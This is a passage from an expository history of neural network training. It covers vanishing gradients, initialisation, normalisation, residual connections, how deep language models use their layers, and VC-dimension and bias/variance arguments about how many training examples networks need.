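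More recent designs remove the squashing curve from the recurrence. Martin and Cundy (2017), in *Parallelizing Linear Recurrent Neural Nets Over Sequence Length*, showed that the steps of a sequence can then be processed in parallel. They trained a modified LSTM on an artificial task with a gap of a million steps. The Linear Recurrent Unit in *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences* (2023) belongs to the same family as state-space models. At every step, it multiplies each part of its state by its own number λ and adds the new input. The factor over q steps is λ^q, so a λ of 0.9999 retains 37% of the signal after 10,000 steps.

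These networks are consistent with the theorems of 1994 because they lack some of the properties the theorems assume. A state with a λ of 0.9999 fades slowly, so it does not store anything for an arbitrary time. It also does not resist noise by itself. If every step adds an independent disturbance, the accumulated noise typically grows to about 70 times the size of a single disturbance. The network has to filter out irrelevant inputs before they reach the state, much as the input gate does in an LSTM cell.

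Long memory also makes training delicate in a way that the product of factors does not capture. *Recurrent neural networks* (2024) explains that the slope for a weight adds up contributions from all past steps, so if the signal hardly fades, thousands of them add up. For example, a state that starts at zero, is multiplied by λ at every step and then receives an input of 1 settles at 1/(1 − λ). The slope of this value with respect to λ is 1/(1 − λ)², which is 100 for a λ of 0.9 and a million for 0.999. When λ is close to 1, a tiny change to it therefore changes the output enormously, even though no factor exceeds 1.

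The 1991 calculation still shapes network design, and *Machine Learning* (2025) lists vanishing and exploding gradients among the reasons for many current architectures. The 1994 trade-off also still holds for networks that store information in attractors. It would have limited sequence learning in general only if every network had to store information that way and pass its errors back through every step.

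## Vanishing gradients across layers in deep networks

Feedforward networks have the same problem, because the error signal must pass back through every layer to reach the first one. This was one reason people believed that, except for convolutional networks, nobody could train a network with more than one or two hidden layers from random starting weights.

The argument relies on the same product of weights and slopes. With logistic units, whose slope is at most 0.25, and weights near 1, ten layers shrink the gradient by a factor of about a million. A training step that changes a weight in the last layer by 0.01 would then change one in the first layer by about 0.00000001.

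Vanishing gradients are worse in a layered network than in a recurrent one in one respect. A recurrent network uses the same weights at every time step, so it can still train them on recent inputs. The first layer of a layered network has its own weights, and if almost no signal reaches them, they stay close to their random starting values and every later layer has to work with a scrambled input. But the problem is easier in another respect, because the designer knows the number of layers in advance and the network does not have to protect a memory from noise, so the 1994 trade-off does not apply. The argument therefore depended on the premise that researchers had to keep the usual units and starting weights.

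### Training one layer at a time

The first widely noticed solution avoided long backward passes. Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, built up a deep network layer by layer, a method that became known as *pretraining*:

- The first hidden layer learns to model the images. Its units switch on or off at random, with probabilities that depend on the image, and then produce a reconstruction of it. The weight between a pixel and a hidden unit rises if the two are on together more often with the real image than with the reconstruction.
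- These weights then stay fixed, and the responses of the hidden units become the training data for the next layer.
- After the last layer, a slower procedure adjusts all the weights together.

For MNIST, they used hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units, with about 1.7 million weights in total. The network misclassified 1.25% of the 10,000 test digits, compared with 1.5% for the best backpropagation networks not tailored to the task and 1.4% for support vector machines. Its lead over support vector machines was about 15 images.

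Their argument did not involve vanishing gradients. They wanted a model that generates images from hidden causes, and the hard part was working out which causes lay behind a given image. The final adjustment did not use backpropagation either. But other researchers soon used pretraining to set the starting weights of networks that they then trained by backpropagation, and for a few years this step seemed necessary. A year after their argument appeared, Hinton wrote in *Learning multiple layers of representation* that backpropagation "did not work well in deep networks" and that training networks to generate their input could overcome its limits.

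Some evidence already suggested that training on unlabelled data was not essential. *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (Glorot and Bengio, 2010) cites a 2007 study in which training one layer at a time with labels also beat ordinary training. Glorot and Bengio therefore looked for what was going wrong in ordinary training.

### Starting weights of the right size

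Glorot and Bengio trained networks with one to five hidden layers of 1,000 units each and tracked the outputs and error signals in every layer. Their main test was Shapeset, which consists of computer-generated 32-by-32-pixel images. Each image contains one or two shapes (triangles, parallelograms or ellipses), and the network has to identify them from nine possible answers. The program that generates the images can produce as many as training needs, so a lack of data could not explain a failure.

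They explained part of the trouble with a short calculation. A unit sums n inputs, each multiplied by its own random weight. If the weights are independent and average zero, the variance of the sum is n × (variance of the weights) × (variance of the inputs). Near zero, the tanh curve is almost a straight line with a slope of 1, so each layer multiplies the variance of the signal by n times the variance of the weights. When the layers are the same size, each layer also multiplies the variance of the error signal by this factor on the way back.

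Researchers usually drew the initial weights uniformly from the range −1/√n to 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to each unit. These weights have a variance of 1/(3n), so each layer cuts the signal's variance to a third, however many units it has. After five layers, the typical signal is about 6% of its original size, and after twenty it would be about 0.002%.

The variance stays constant if n times the variance of the weights equals 1. When neighbouring layers differ in size, the forward pass needs a weight variance of 1/inputs and the backward pass needs 1/outputs. Glorot and Bengio compromised on 2/(inputs + outputs). For layers of 1,000 units, this remedy widens the range of starting weights from ±0.032 to ±0.055, a factor of about 1.7.

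The table gives test errors for networks with five hidden layers. The last column is for small greyscale ImageNet images in ten classes.

| Units and starting weights | Shapeset | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Small ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, old | 82.6% | 2.21% | 57.3% | 70.7% |
| Tanh, old | 27.2% | 1.76% | 55.9% | 70.6% |
| Tanh, new | 15.6% | 1.64% | 52.9% | 68.6% |

The new weights cut the error on Shapeset by more than 40% but made much less difference on the other datasets. The logistic network did little better on Shapeset than guessing, which would give an error of about 89% if all nine answers were equally common.

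The 0.25 limit on the slope only partly explains why the logistic networks failed. Early in training, the outputs of the last hidden layer dropped to almost 0, where the logistic curve is nearly flat, so very little error signal passed back. A network with four hidden layers recovered after about 100 passes through the data, but one with five never did. Glorot and Bengio suspected that the random lower layers at first give the output layer nothing useful, so training pushes the last hidden layer's outputs towards 0 to reduce their influence. The tanh curve is steepest at 0, so tanh units can still pass the error signal back when their outputs are near 0.

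They were also surprised to find that the early layers of the tanh networks did not have smaller weight gradients than the later ones. With the old initial weights, the error signal shrank on its way back, but the weight gradients were about equally small in every layer. Each gradient is the product of an input, which shrinks on the way forward, and an error signal, which shrinks on the way back, so the two effects cancel out across layers. During training, the lower layers soon had larger gradients than the upper ones. The simple picture in which the top layers train while the bottom layers stay frozen was therefore wrong for these networks. Many of their other observations remained unexplained.

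Glorot and Bengio concluded that keeping the factor for each layer near 1 removes a good part of the advantage of pretraining.

### Rectified units

The rectified linear unit (ReLU) has a slope of 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. The activation function therefore no longer shrinks the gradient along a path of active units, however many layers the path crosses. In *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (2011), Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Bengio presented results with these units as a step towards closing the performance gap between networks with and without pretraining.

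The network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 had rectified units and eight layers of weights, and its makers trained it from random weights without pretraining. Dan Cireşan and colleagues had already trained deep networks this way on handwritten digits in 2010. These results refuted the claim in its original form. Depth also mattered to the 2012 result. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that removing any one convolutional layer made the network worse, although each held at most 1% of the weights.

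Rectified units need larger starting weights than tanh units. About half of their weighted input sums are negative and give an output of 0, so the mean square of the outputs is half the variance of the sums. If each unit has n inputs and the weights have variance 1/n, thirty such layers shrink the typical signal by a factor of 2¹⁵, or about 33,000. *He initialisation*, which Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2015, cancels this loss by doubling the variance of the weights to 2/n.

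AlexNet (2012) did not use this remedy. Its initial weights all had a standard deviation of 0.01, regardless of layer size. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, the number of inputs times the variance is 0.41, about a fifth of the later recommendation. Initial biases of 1 in several layers gave the rectified units positive inputs at the start and sped up early learning. So poor starting weights did not prevent a network of this depth from learning.

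### Normalisation

Good starting weights control the size of the signal only at the start, and training then changes the weights. *Batch normalisation*, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2015, corrects the size at every training step. For each unit, it computes the mean and variance over the current batch of examples and applies

output = γ × (x − mean) / √(variance + ε) + β

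where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and training sets γ and β. For example, the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 have a mean of 5 and a variance of 5, so before γ and β they become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the layer's weights were a thousand times smaller, the four values would shrink to 0.002, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.008, but the normalised values would be the same as long as ε is small enough. The error signal that passes back through the layer would not change either.

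In *Transformers without Normalization*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) write that batch normalisation made vision networks converge drastically faster and better, and that virtually all modern networks now contain some form of it. Most transformers use *layer normalisation*, which computes the mean and variance over each token's values instead of over a batch.

### Degradation and residual connections

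By 2015 networks with tens of layers trained reliably, but adding more layers made them worse. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained plain convolutional networks with 20 and 56 layers on CIFAR-10. The 56-layer network had a higher error on both the training and test images, so overfitting was not the cause.

This result is odd because a deeper network can always copy a shallower one. If the first 20 layers have the weights of the trained 20-layer network and the other 36 pass their input on unchanged, the training error is the same. So a better solution existed, but gradient descent did not find it. Kaiming He and colleagues called this problem *degradation*.

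"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" (2015) found that a 34-layer plain network, one without shortcut connections, had higher training error than an 18-layer one, and argued that vanishing gradients were unlikely to be the cause. The networks used batch normalisation, and the measured error signals were of a healthy size. The 34-layer network still reached competitive accuracy on ImageNet, and training it three times as long did not remove the problem. The paper conjectured that deep plain networks converge exponentially slowly but left the cause for later work.

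Their remedy was the *residual connection*, a shortcut that adds the input of a small group of layers to its output:

output = x + F(x)

where F is what the layers compute. To pass the input on unchanged, the layers only have to push their weights towards zero, which is easier than learning to copy the input exactly. The shortcut has no weights and adds almost no arithmetic, so He and colleagues could compare networks that were the same in every other respect. The table gives the share of ImageNet validation images for which the network's first answer was wrong.

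| Layers | Plain network | Residual network |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| 34 | 28.5% | 25.0% |
| 50 | not reported | 22.9% |
| 101 | not reported | 21.8% |
| 152 | not reported | 21.4% |

The three deepest networks use blocks with three layers instead of two to reduce computation, so they differ from the others in more than depth. The 152-layer network needed 11.3 billion multiply-adds per image, fewer than the 19.6 billion of VGG-19, an earlier network with 19 layers. A combination of six residual networks won the 2015 ImageNet contest. The right answer was missing from its first five guesses for 3.57% of the test images.

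Shortcuts also help the gradient reach earlier layers. The error signal passes back through the addition unchanged, much as an LSTM cell keeps a signal constant over time, and the signal through F is added to it. Highway networks, which Schmidhuber and two colleagues published in the same year, placed LSTM-style gates on the shortcuts. Kaiming He and colleagues left out the gates, so their shortcuts can never close. Gradients did not vanish in the plain networks either, so this effect alone cannot explain the gain.

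On CIFAR-10, the test error of residual networks fell from 8.75% with 20 layers to 6.43% with 110, while a plain 110-layer network stayed above 60%. A residual network with 1,202 layers also trained without difficulty, reaching a training error below 0.1%, so the ability to train the network no longer limited depth on this task. Its test error was 7.93%, higher than the 110-layer network's. He and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, since the network had 19.4 million weights and only 50,000 training images.

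### Ten thousand plain layers

Deep networks usually combined several of these remedies, so their success did not show which were necessary. In *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018) removed residual connections and batch normalisation and relied only on the choice of starting weights.

Keeping the average size of the signal constant is not enough at extreme depth. Suppose each layer multiplies the signal by 1.1 in one direction and by 0.9 in another. The average size hardly changes in one layer, but over many layers one part explodes and the other vanishes. Xiao and colleagues therefore started with *orthogonal* weights, which rotate the signal without stretching or shrinking it. They also kept the tanh units close to zero, where the curve is almost straight.

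Convolutions cause a further problem because each unit mixes values from neighbouring positions, and thousands of layers of mixing wipe out the differences between parts of the image. In their best method, only the centre of each window has nonzero weights at the start, so positions don't mix until training changes the other weights.

With 4,000 layers and ordinary random weights, a network was still below 60% accuracy on MNIST after 90,000 training steps. With orthogonal weights, it reached 95% after 10,000 steps. With the centre-only version, networks of 10,000 layers reached 99% on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10, and deeper networks did not need more passes through the data.

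So neither shortcuts nor normalisation is necessary for a signal to cross thousands of layers. The experiments also suggest that degradation is not inevitable in plain networks. The researchers trained networks of 32 to 8,192 layers on CIFAR-10, and all but the deepest, which they stopped training early, fitted every training image. But they did not try ImageNet, where He and colleagues had also found degradation.

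The extra depth did not improve accuracy on new images, which stopped rising after tens or hundreds of layers. The 82% accuracy is well below the 93.6% of He and colleagues' 110-layer network. Part of this gap comes from the design, which shrank the images early to save computation and used no standard tricks such as lowering the step size during training. Without the early shrinking, a 50-layer network reached 89.9%. Xiao and colleagues concluded that shortcuts and normalisation probably help networks to generalise, as well as making them easier to train.

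Zhu and colleagues kept a transformer's residual connections but replaced each normalisation layer with γ × tanh(αx) + β, where training sets α, β and γ. This function needs no averages. It keeps most values almost in proportion and squashes the few extreme ones, much as layer normalisation does in trained networks. They trained versions of Meta's LLaMA language model with 7 to 70 billion weights on 200 billion tokens. The largest had the same training loss as the normalised version (1.45) and the same average score on 15 tasks (0.549). The language models did need a different starting value for α and one extra weight, so some tuning remained. A squashing function, which caused much of the original vanishing-gradient problem, can thus help deep networks train if it acts inside a block with a shortcut around it.

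### A thousand layers in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, networks for tasks such as controlling a simulated robot typically had only two to five layers in 2025. Earlier attempts to make them deeper had brought little or no benefit. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) went up to 1,024 layers by combining residual connections, layer normalisation and Swish, a smooth activation function similar to the rectified unit.

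The programs received no demonstrations and no rewards. They learned to tell which later situations belonged to the same attempt as a given action, and then chose actions likely to lead to the goal. Deeper networks spent 2 to 5 times as long near the goal as four-layer networks did in robot-arm tasks, over 20 times as long in large mazes and over 50 times as long in humanoid tasks. The largest ratios partly reflect how badly the four-layer networks did. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the goal. With 16 it walked, and with 256 it learned to vault over a wall.

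Depth was also more efficient than width. On all three tasks used for the comparison, a network with 8 layers of 256 units beat one with 4 layers of 2,048. But depth helped only with suitable data and training methods. Rival methods that learn by updating their own estimates of future reward gained nothing beyond four layers, and depth made little difference when the program learned from a fixed set of recordings. When a four-layer network collected the experience, a deep network learned no more from it than a shallow one.

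Exploding signals also remained a problem. At 1,024 layers, the error of the network that chooses the actions exploded at the start of training, so Wang and colleagues kept that network at 512 layers and deepened only the networks that evaluate the actions.

### How much depth language models use

Most practical language models have fewer than 80 layers by the usual count, according to *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026). Designers can train all of these layers, but several studies suggest that the later ones contribute less.

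Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured how much each layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 models adds to the running sum that the shortcuts carry through the network. In the 70-billion-weight Llama model, the contribution dropped sharply about halfway through and recovered only in the last few layers. They then skipped layers one at a time. Skipping one in the second half hardly changed what later layers computed or what the model predicted for later words, though it still affected the prediction of the current word. They infer that the second half mainly refines an existing prediction.

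They also looked for signs that harder problems use more layers, and found none. When they mapped a shallow Qwen model onto a deeper one, layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the deeper model spread the same computation over more steps. But most of the detailed measurements used ten arithmetic problems. Also, across 132 language models, greater depth still predicted better scores after they controlled for other measures of size.

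Part of the drop follows from the design. A running sum grows as layers add to it, so a contribution of constant size becomes a smaller share of the total. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, calculated this effect for a related measure that compares the running sums at different layers. It ranges from 1, if the sums are all alike, to the number of layers, if they are unrelated. Even if every layer added something completely new, the value for a network with L layers would be only 2L/(L + 1), or 1.94 for 32 layers. The sums after layers 31 and 32 share 31 of their 32 contributions, so they are bound to be similar.

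Gahtan and colleagues measured sixteen language models, and fifteen were 20% to 44% below this reference, largely because different layers made similar contributions. They warn that a low value does not prove the layers are idle. This warning does not invalidate the skipping experiments, which measure effects on later computation directly.

Other recent work also finds diminishing returns, with some disagreement about whether the extra layers are wasted:

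- *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) compares models with 12 and 32 layers. The deeper one performed better but had only 18 layers that contributed substantially, against 12 in the other, for 2.56 times as many weights.
- *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports that the loss of language models falls in inverse proportion to depth, probably because similar layers average out each other's errors. Under such a rule, going from 20 to 40 layers removes as much loss as all further layers together could.
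- *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) finds some evidence that models do adjust. In the clearest cases, they arrived at plausible predictions earlier for easier tasks.

*The Depth Delusion* (2026) goes further, arguing that beyond a critical depth, more layers make a model worse. This depth grows only as the width to the power 0.44, so doubling the width raises it by about 36%. By that rule, GPT-3 and other large models would be 3.6 to 4.9 times too deep. But the experiments stop at 7 billion weights, a small fraction of GPT-3's size, so the conclusion, like the older arguments, depends on an extra assumption, in this case that the rule holds for much larger models.

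Researchers are now revising the residual connection. The standard version adds the outputs of all earlier layers with equal weight, so the first layers' direct share shrinks as the network gets deeper. *Attention Residuals*, which the Kimi team at the Chinese company Moonshot introduced in 2026, instead give each layer a weighted average of the earlier outputs. *Depth Memory* (2026) explains that each layer compares a learned query with the earlier outputs to set their weights. This is the same method that shortened the path through time in recurrent networks, applied across layers.

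Storing every earlier output takes more memory, and a simple implementation can triple the data kept during training. The 80-billion-weight language model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) therefore adds up outputs as before within blocks of eight layers and uses the weighted average only between blocks.

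## Parameters against examples

A network with enough weights can fit any set of answers, including wrong ones, so a good fit to the training examples is no evidence that it has found the rule behind them. Critics therefore argued that the number of examples has to grow with the number of weights, and that nobody could collect enough labelled examples for the many weights a vision or speech network needs.

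### VC dimension

The most precise version of the argument uses the *Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension*, the size of the largest set of inputs that a class of models can label in every possible way.

Straight lines in the plane are a simple class of models, in which each line labels the points on one side yes and those on the other side no. Lines can produce all eight labelings of a triangle's corners, because a line can separate any one corner from the other two or leave all three on the same side. No set of four points allows this. If the points are the corners of a square, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other pair, which is the XOR problem again. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line can separate it from them. Lines in the plane therefore have a VC dimension of 3, equal to the number of adjustable values in a line (two weights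 and a threshold). For a single threshold unit with k inputs, the VC dimension is k + 1.

Some line fits any three such points whatever their labels are, so fitting them is no evidence that the line will do well on new points. By a standard bound, lines can produce at most about 744,000 of the more than 10³⁰ possible labellings of 100 points. If a line fits all 100, luck is a very unlikely explanation, and the line will probably do well on new points from the same source. In general, success in training becomes evidence of success on new data once the examples clearly outnumber the VC dimension.

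### Ten examples per weight

Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, calculated how many examples this takes for networks of threshold units. They proved that a network with W weights and N units has a VC dimension of at most 2W log₂(eN), where e is about 2.718, so the limit grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. From this and earlier theorems they derived two results for a tolerated error ε:

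- **Enough examples.** Suppose the network is trained on at least (32W/ε) × ln(32N/ε) random examples and gets all but a fraction ε/2 of them right. It will then almost certainly get all but a fraction ε of new examples right.
- **Too few examples.** Suppose the network has one hidden layer and the number of examples is below a certain multiple of W/ε. Then for any training method there are distributions of examples on which it has at least a 1% chance of ending with an error above ε, even though some setting of the weights makes no errors at all.

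For a network with 20 inputs and 10 hidden units, which has 221 weights, the first result requires about 578,000 examples at an error of 10%. Baum and Haussler wrote that its constant of 32 was undoubtedly too large and that the true constants were probably closer to 1. Dropping constants and logarithms gave them a rule of thumb of W/ε examples, or ten per weight at an error of 10%, which comes to 2,210 for this network. The engineer Bernard Widrow had already suggested this rule, and they thought it worked fairly well in practice.

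Only the second result could support a ceiling, but it covers only classification into two classes under the worst possible distribution of examples. It also assumes threshold units, which are either on or off. Even then, it guarantees only a 1% chance of failure. Bartlett (1993), in *Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension Bounds for Two- and Three-Layer Networks*, extended this kind of bound to some three-layer networks, but again for threshold units and the worst case. Neither result establishes how many examples photographs or speech require. Baum and Haussler also found that if training sets most of the weights to zero, the number of examples needed depends mainly on how many weights remain.

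The network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest had 60 million weights, and its first answer was wrong for 37.5% of the test images from the 2010 contest. By the rule of thumb, it needed 160 million training examples (60 million divided by 0.375), but it had 1.2 million, less than 1% of that. For 1.2 million images, the rule would have justified only 450,000 weights. The calculation applies a rule of thumb, not a theorem about this network, which had rectified units, chose among 1,000 classes and learned from ordinary photographs.

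*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* contains a similar calculation. A label that picks one of 1,000 classes carries about 10 bits, so 1.2 million labels carry about 12 million bits, or a fifth of a bit per weight. Krizhevsky and his co-authors judged this too little to set so many weights without considerable overfitting, and the network did overfit until they added countermeasures such as training on shifted and mirrored copies of the images. Each image had 2,048 possible variants, but these don't count as separate examples under the rule, which assumes independent examples, because variants of one photograph are nearly the same picture. The concern about overfitting was justified, but the rule overestimated the number of images needed by a factor of more than 100.

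### The split into bias and variance

In *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (1992), Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat argued more broadly that examples would run out. They asked how much a network's error depends on which training set it gets.

For a given input, let g be the best possible prediction, which is the average of the right answers for that input. Let f be the prediction of a network trained on one particular training set, and let f̄ be the average of f over all the training sets of the same size that chance could have supplied. The difference between f and g has two parts:

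f − g = (f − f̄) + (f̄ − g)

Squaring this gives (f − f̄)² + (f̄ − g)² + 2(f − f̄)(f̄ − g). The next step is to average over all training sets. In the last term, f̄ − g is the same for every training set and f − f̄ averages to zero, so the term disappears. What remains is

average of (f − g)² = (f̄ − g)² + average of (f − f̄)²

The first term on the right is the (squared) *bias* and the second is the *variance*. For example, suppose the best prediction is 10, and networks trained on three different training sets predict 7, 9 and 11. Their squared errors are 9, 1 and 1, which average 3.67. The average prediction is 9, so the squared bias is 1. The predictions differ from 9 by 2, 0 and 2, so the variance is (4 + 0 + 4)/3, or 2.67. The squared bias and variance add up to 3.67, the average squared error.

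A model that always gives the same answer has no variance but usually a large bias. One that passes through every training point has little bias near those points, but it copies their noise. Geman and colleagues expected the same tradeoff with network size. A network with one hidden unit can compute few functions and is probably biased, while one with many hidden units can compute almost any function and varies with its training set.

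The equation holds for every learning method. The dilemma is the further claim that lowering one term tends to raise the other, so that only more examples can make both small. This claim does not follow from the derivation.

### Handwritten numerals with 200 examples

Geman and colleagues first tested the trade-off on artificial data, in which a sine curve divided a rectangle into two classes. Each training set had 100 points. The largest network, with 15 hidden units, did best when the curve alone determined the class, but a network with a single hidden unit did best when they made the labels partly random. With partly random labels, a network with five hidden units had a variance of about 0.13 and a bias of only 0.05, so most of the error came from the choice of training points.

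The main experiment used 1,200 digits that 12 people had written at Bell Labs, reduced to 16 by 16 black or white pixels. These were too easy to classify, so Geman and colleagues flipped each pixel with a probability of 20%. They kept 600 digits for testing and drew training sets of 200, with 20 of each digit, from the rest. For most network sizes they trained 50 networks on different training sets to measure bias and variance separately.

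With four hidden units, the error on the test digits was lowest after about 100 training steps and then rose, while the error on the training digits kept falling. Bias fell and variance grew as training went on. As the number of hidden units increased to 24, bias again fell and variance mostly rose. The lowest total error was about 2 on the paper's scale, which corresponds to roughly 40% wrong answers. This figure is somewhat optimistic, because the number of training steps for each network size was chosen using the error on the test digits.

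The variance dipped for the largest networks, which Geman and colleagues attributed to stopping training early and to incomplete convergence. Much later, researchers found that test error can fall again in networks far larger than the training data seems to justify, a pattern called double descent. The 1992 dip is too little evidence to count as an early case, because the largest network size was tried with only ten training sets.

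These experiments support the trade-off for small training sets. Geman and colleagues trained on 200 digits throughout, so they did not measure how the error falls as the training set grows. Their conclusions about the limits of neural networks therefore depended on further argument.

### The argument from the size of the input space

Geman and colleagues accepted that a neural network can in principle learn any task. If it grows slowly enough as examples accumulate, both bias and variance go to zero. Their objection was that this happens only in the limit of infinite data, and they argued as follows:

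- A general-purpose network has low bias, and therefore high variance unless its training set is very large.
- For perception, the inputs have so many dimensions that no training set can cover them. Even their tiny black-and-white images can take 2²⁵⁶ forms, or about 10⁷⁷.
- The network must therefore extrapolate to inputs unlike those it has seen. It will do so by some general preference, such as for smooth functions, and this preference will usually not suit the task.
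- So the important properties of the task have to be built in. Learning can at most adjust them.

Their example was a machine that reads any character a person can read, in any style, size, material or lighting. They wrote that a sufficiently large training set for such tasks "exists only in theory". They called the training sets that a general method would need "prohibitively large" and added that parallel machines and fast hardware do not help, because the shortage is of examples, not speed. They also saw no reason to expect networks with trained hidden units to do much better than other general methods, such as averaging the answers of similar training examples.

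They did not reject learning from examples altogether. They thought general methods suited problems like lending, where there are records of many thousands of loans and about 20 facts on each applicant. General Motors had cut the scrap rate at a foundry by more than 75% with a method that learned from 470 castings described by 80 variables. They thought this worked because the company only needed to find some settings that produced good castings, not predict the result for every possible setting.

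To show what designed bias can do, Geman and colleagues went back to the clean digits and compared a neural network with two other methods. The first gave each new digit the most common label among the training digits that differed from it in the fewest pixels, and it performed almost identically to the network. The second also used the most similar training digits, but measured similarity by how far one image had to be stretched and bent to match the other, so that a shifted digit counted as the same digit. Its error was markedly lower with the same training examples. They concluded that choosing the right representation was a more fundamental problem than learning.

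### Oversized networks in the 1990s

The bias/variance argument implies that a network with far more weights than examples should do badly on new examples. There was already some evidence against this in 1991, when Gale Martin and James Pittman, who trained networks to read hand-printed letters and digits, reported "only marginal and inconsistent indications" that limiting a network's size improved generalisation. Geman and colleagues cited them for observing that the picture for handwriting was complicated.

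Lawrence and colleagues tested the prediction in 1996 on a task with a known perfect solution. They trained "student" networks with 10 to 50 hidden units to imitate a "teacher" network with 20 inputs, 10 hidden units and random weights. They used training sets of 200, 2,000 and 20,000 examples, trained ten networks of each size for 500,000 updates and did nothing to prevent overfitting. Since ten hidden units were enough for a perfect solution, one would expect every additional unit to worsen the results.

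With 2,000 or 20,000 training examples, the student networks with 40 hidden units did best on new examples, on average. With 200 training examples, those with 30 hidden units (661 weights) did best, although all the networks did poorly. Students with fewer than ten hidden units did even worse.

Lawrence and colleagues thought the larger networks did better because they were easier to train. They expected the advantage to disappear if training could find the perfect solution in the smaller ones. With 20,000 examples, the advantage shrank when they compared the best run of each size instead of the average.

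For their test on real data, they trained networks to recognise ten people from five photographs of each. The largest network, with 18,210 weights, made the fewest errors, and still did when all the networks trained for twice as long. By the rule of thumb, a network of that size would have needed about 182,000 photographs to reach an error of 10%, but it trained on 50. The test was small, and the researchers did not present it as a serious method of recognising faces.

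Caruana, Lawrence and Giles published a wider study, *Overfitting in Neural Nets*, in 2000. They trained networks with 2 to 800 hidden units on seven problems, including pronouncing English text, steering a car and predicting sonar readings for a robot. They used training sets of only 100 to 1,000 examples so that overfitting was possible. They stopped training when the error on new examples was lowest, a method called *early stopping*. The largest networks did worse than smaller ones on only three of the seven problems, and the difference was so small that it took many runs to confirm. Using a network that was slightly too small usually increased the error more than using one that was far too large.

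The table compares the largest networks in these studies with the 2012 network. The rule of thumb allows 0.1 weights per example for an error of 10%.

| Network | Weights | Training examples | Weights per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals, Geman and colleagues | 6,418 | 200 | 32 |
| Faces, Lawrence and colleagues | 18,210 | 50 | 364 |
| Largest network, Caruana and colleagues | about 100,000 | at most 1,000 | at least 100 |
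| ImageNet, 2012 | 60 million | 1.2 million | 50 |

Caruana and colleagues also investigated why the extra weights did so little harm. Training starts from small weights, which make the network compute a smooth, simple function. Large weights develop only after many updates, so the network learns simple functions before complicated ones. To test this, they saved the best networks with 10, 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 hidden units on the pronunciation task. They then trained a network with 800 hidden units and compared its outputs with those of the saved networks after each pass through the data. It first came closest to the 10-unit network, then to the 25-unit one, then to the 50-unit one, and so on. Early stopping can therefore halt a network that is too large at about the point that a network of the right size would have reached.

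The effect of having many parameters depends on the training method. Caruana and colleagues fitted a curve that was gentle in one half and steep in the other. Backpropagation fitted both halves well even with 100 hidden units. Conjugate gradient, a faster method that uses the curvature of the error surface, reached a lower training error but overfitted the gentle half. Networks with the same number of weights, trained on the same examples, can generalise differently, and no rule based only on the numbers of weights and examples can explain the difference.

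### The size of the weights

Peter Bartlett, who had extended the bounds based on the number of weights, then found a bound that does not depend on that number. He announced it in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important* and published the full version in *The Sample Complexity of Pattern-Classification with Neural Networks* (1998).

VC theory counts only whether an answer is right or wrong. Bartlett also used the number that the network outputs, which training pushes towards 1 for one class and −1 for the other. He counted a training example as *distinctly correct* only if the output had the right sign and was at least a certain distance from zero. He then replaced the VC dimension with the size of the largest set of inputs that the networks can label in every possible way by at least that distance.

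This changes which networks count as large. Suppose each hidden unit's output lies between −1 and 1, and the absolute values of the output weights add up to at most 2. The network's output then lies between −2 and 2, whether it has 10 hidden units or 10,000. With enough units, such a network may still be able to label any number of inputs arbitrarily, but only with outputs very close to zero. Its VC dimension can therefore be infinite while the new measure stays finite for every distance.

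Bartlett's bound applies to networks with ℓ layers in which the sizes of the weights into each unit add up to at most A. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error on new examples exceeds the share of training examples that are not distinctly correct by at most about

(cA)^(ℓ(ℓ+1)/2) × √(log n / m)

where m is the number of training examples, n the number of inputs and c a constant. The result offers a plausible reason why networks succeed with far fewer examples than weights. It also supports early stopping and *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Caruana and colleagues found that backpropagation typically ended with smaller weights than conjugate gradient did, as one would expect if small weights were the reason for its better results.

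Baum and Haussler's theorem is still true. Bartlett pointed out that VC bounds are close to the best possible for methods that look only at which training examples the network gets right or wrong. But networks with small weights, trained to give clear answers, are not the worst case that these bounds describe.

However, his bound is no better than theirs at predicting how many examples a deep network needs. With two layers, doubling A raises the required number of examples by a factor of 2⁶, or 64. With eight layers, as in the 2012 network, the factor is 2⁷², or nearly five billion trillion. Theorists have since worked on much tighter bounds, but in the 1990s the bound mainly showed that counting weights was the wrong way to estimate how many examples a network needs.

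### Built-in structure and larger datasets

Geman and colleagues were right that built-in structure helps a great deal, and they cited LeCun's early network for reading postal codes as an example. Convolution is a designed bias in their sense because it builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that a useful feature is useful anywhere in the image. In the 2012 network, a unit in the first layer takes input from a patch of 11 by 11 pixels in three colours and needs 363 weights, which it shares with the units that detect the same feature elsewhere. A unit connected to the whole image would need 150,528 weights, more than four times as many as the entire first layer.

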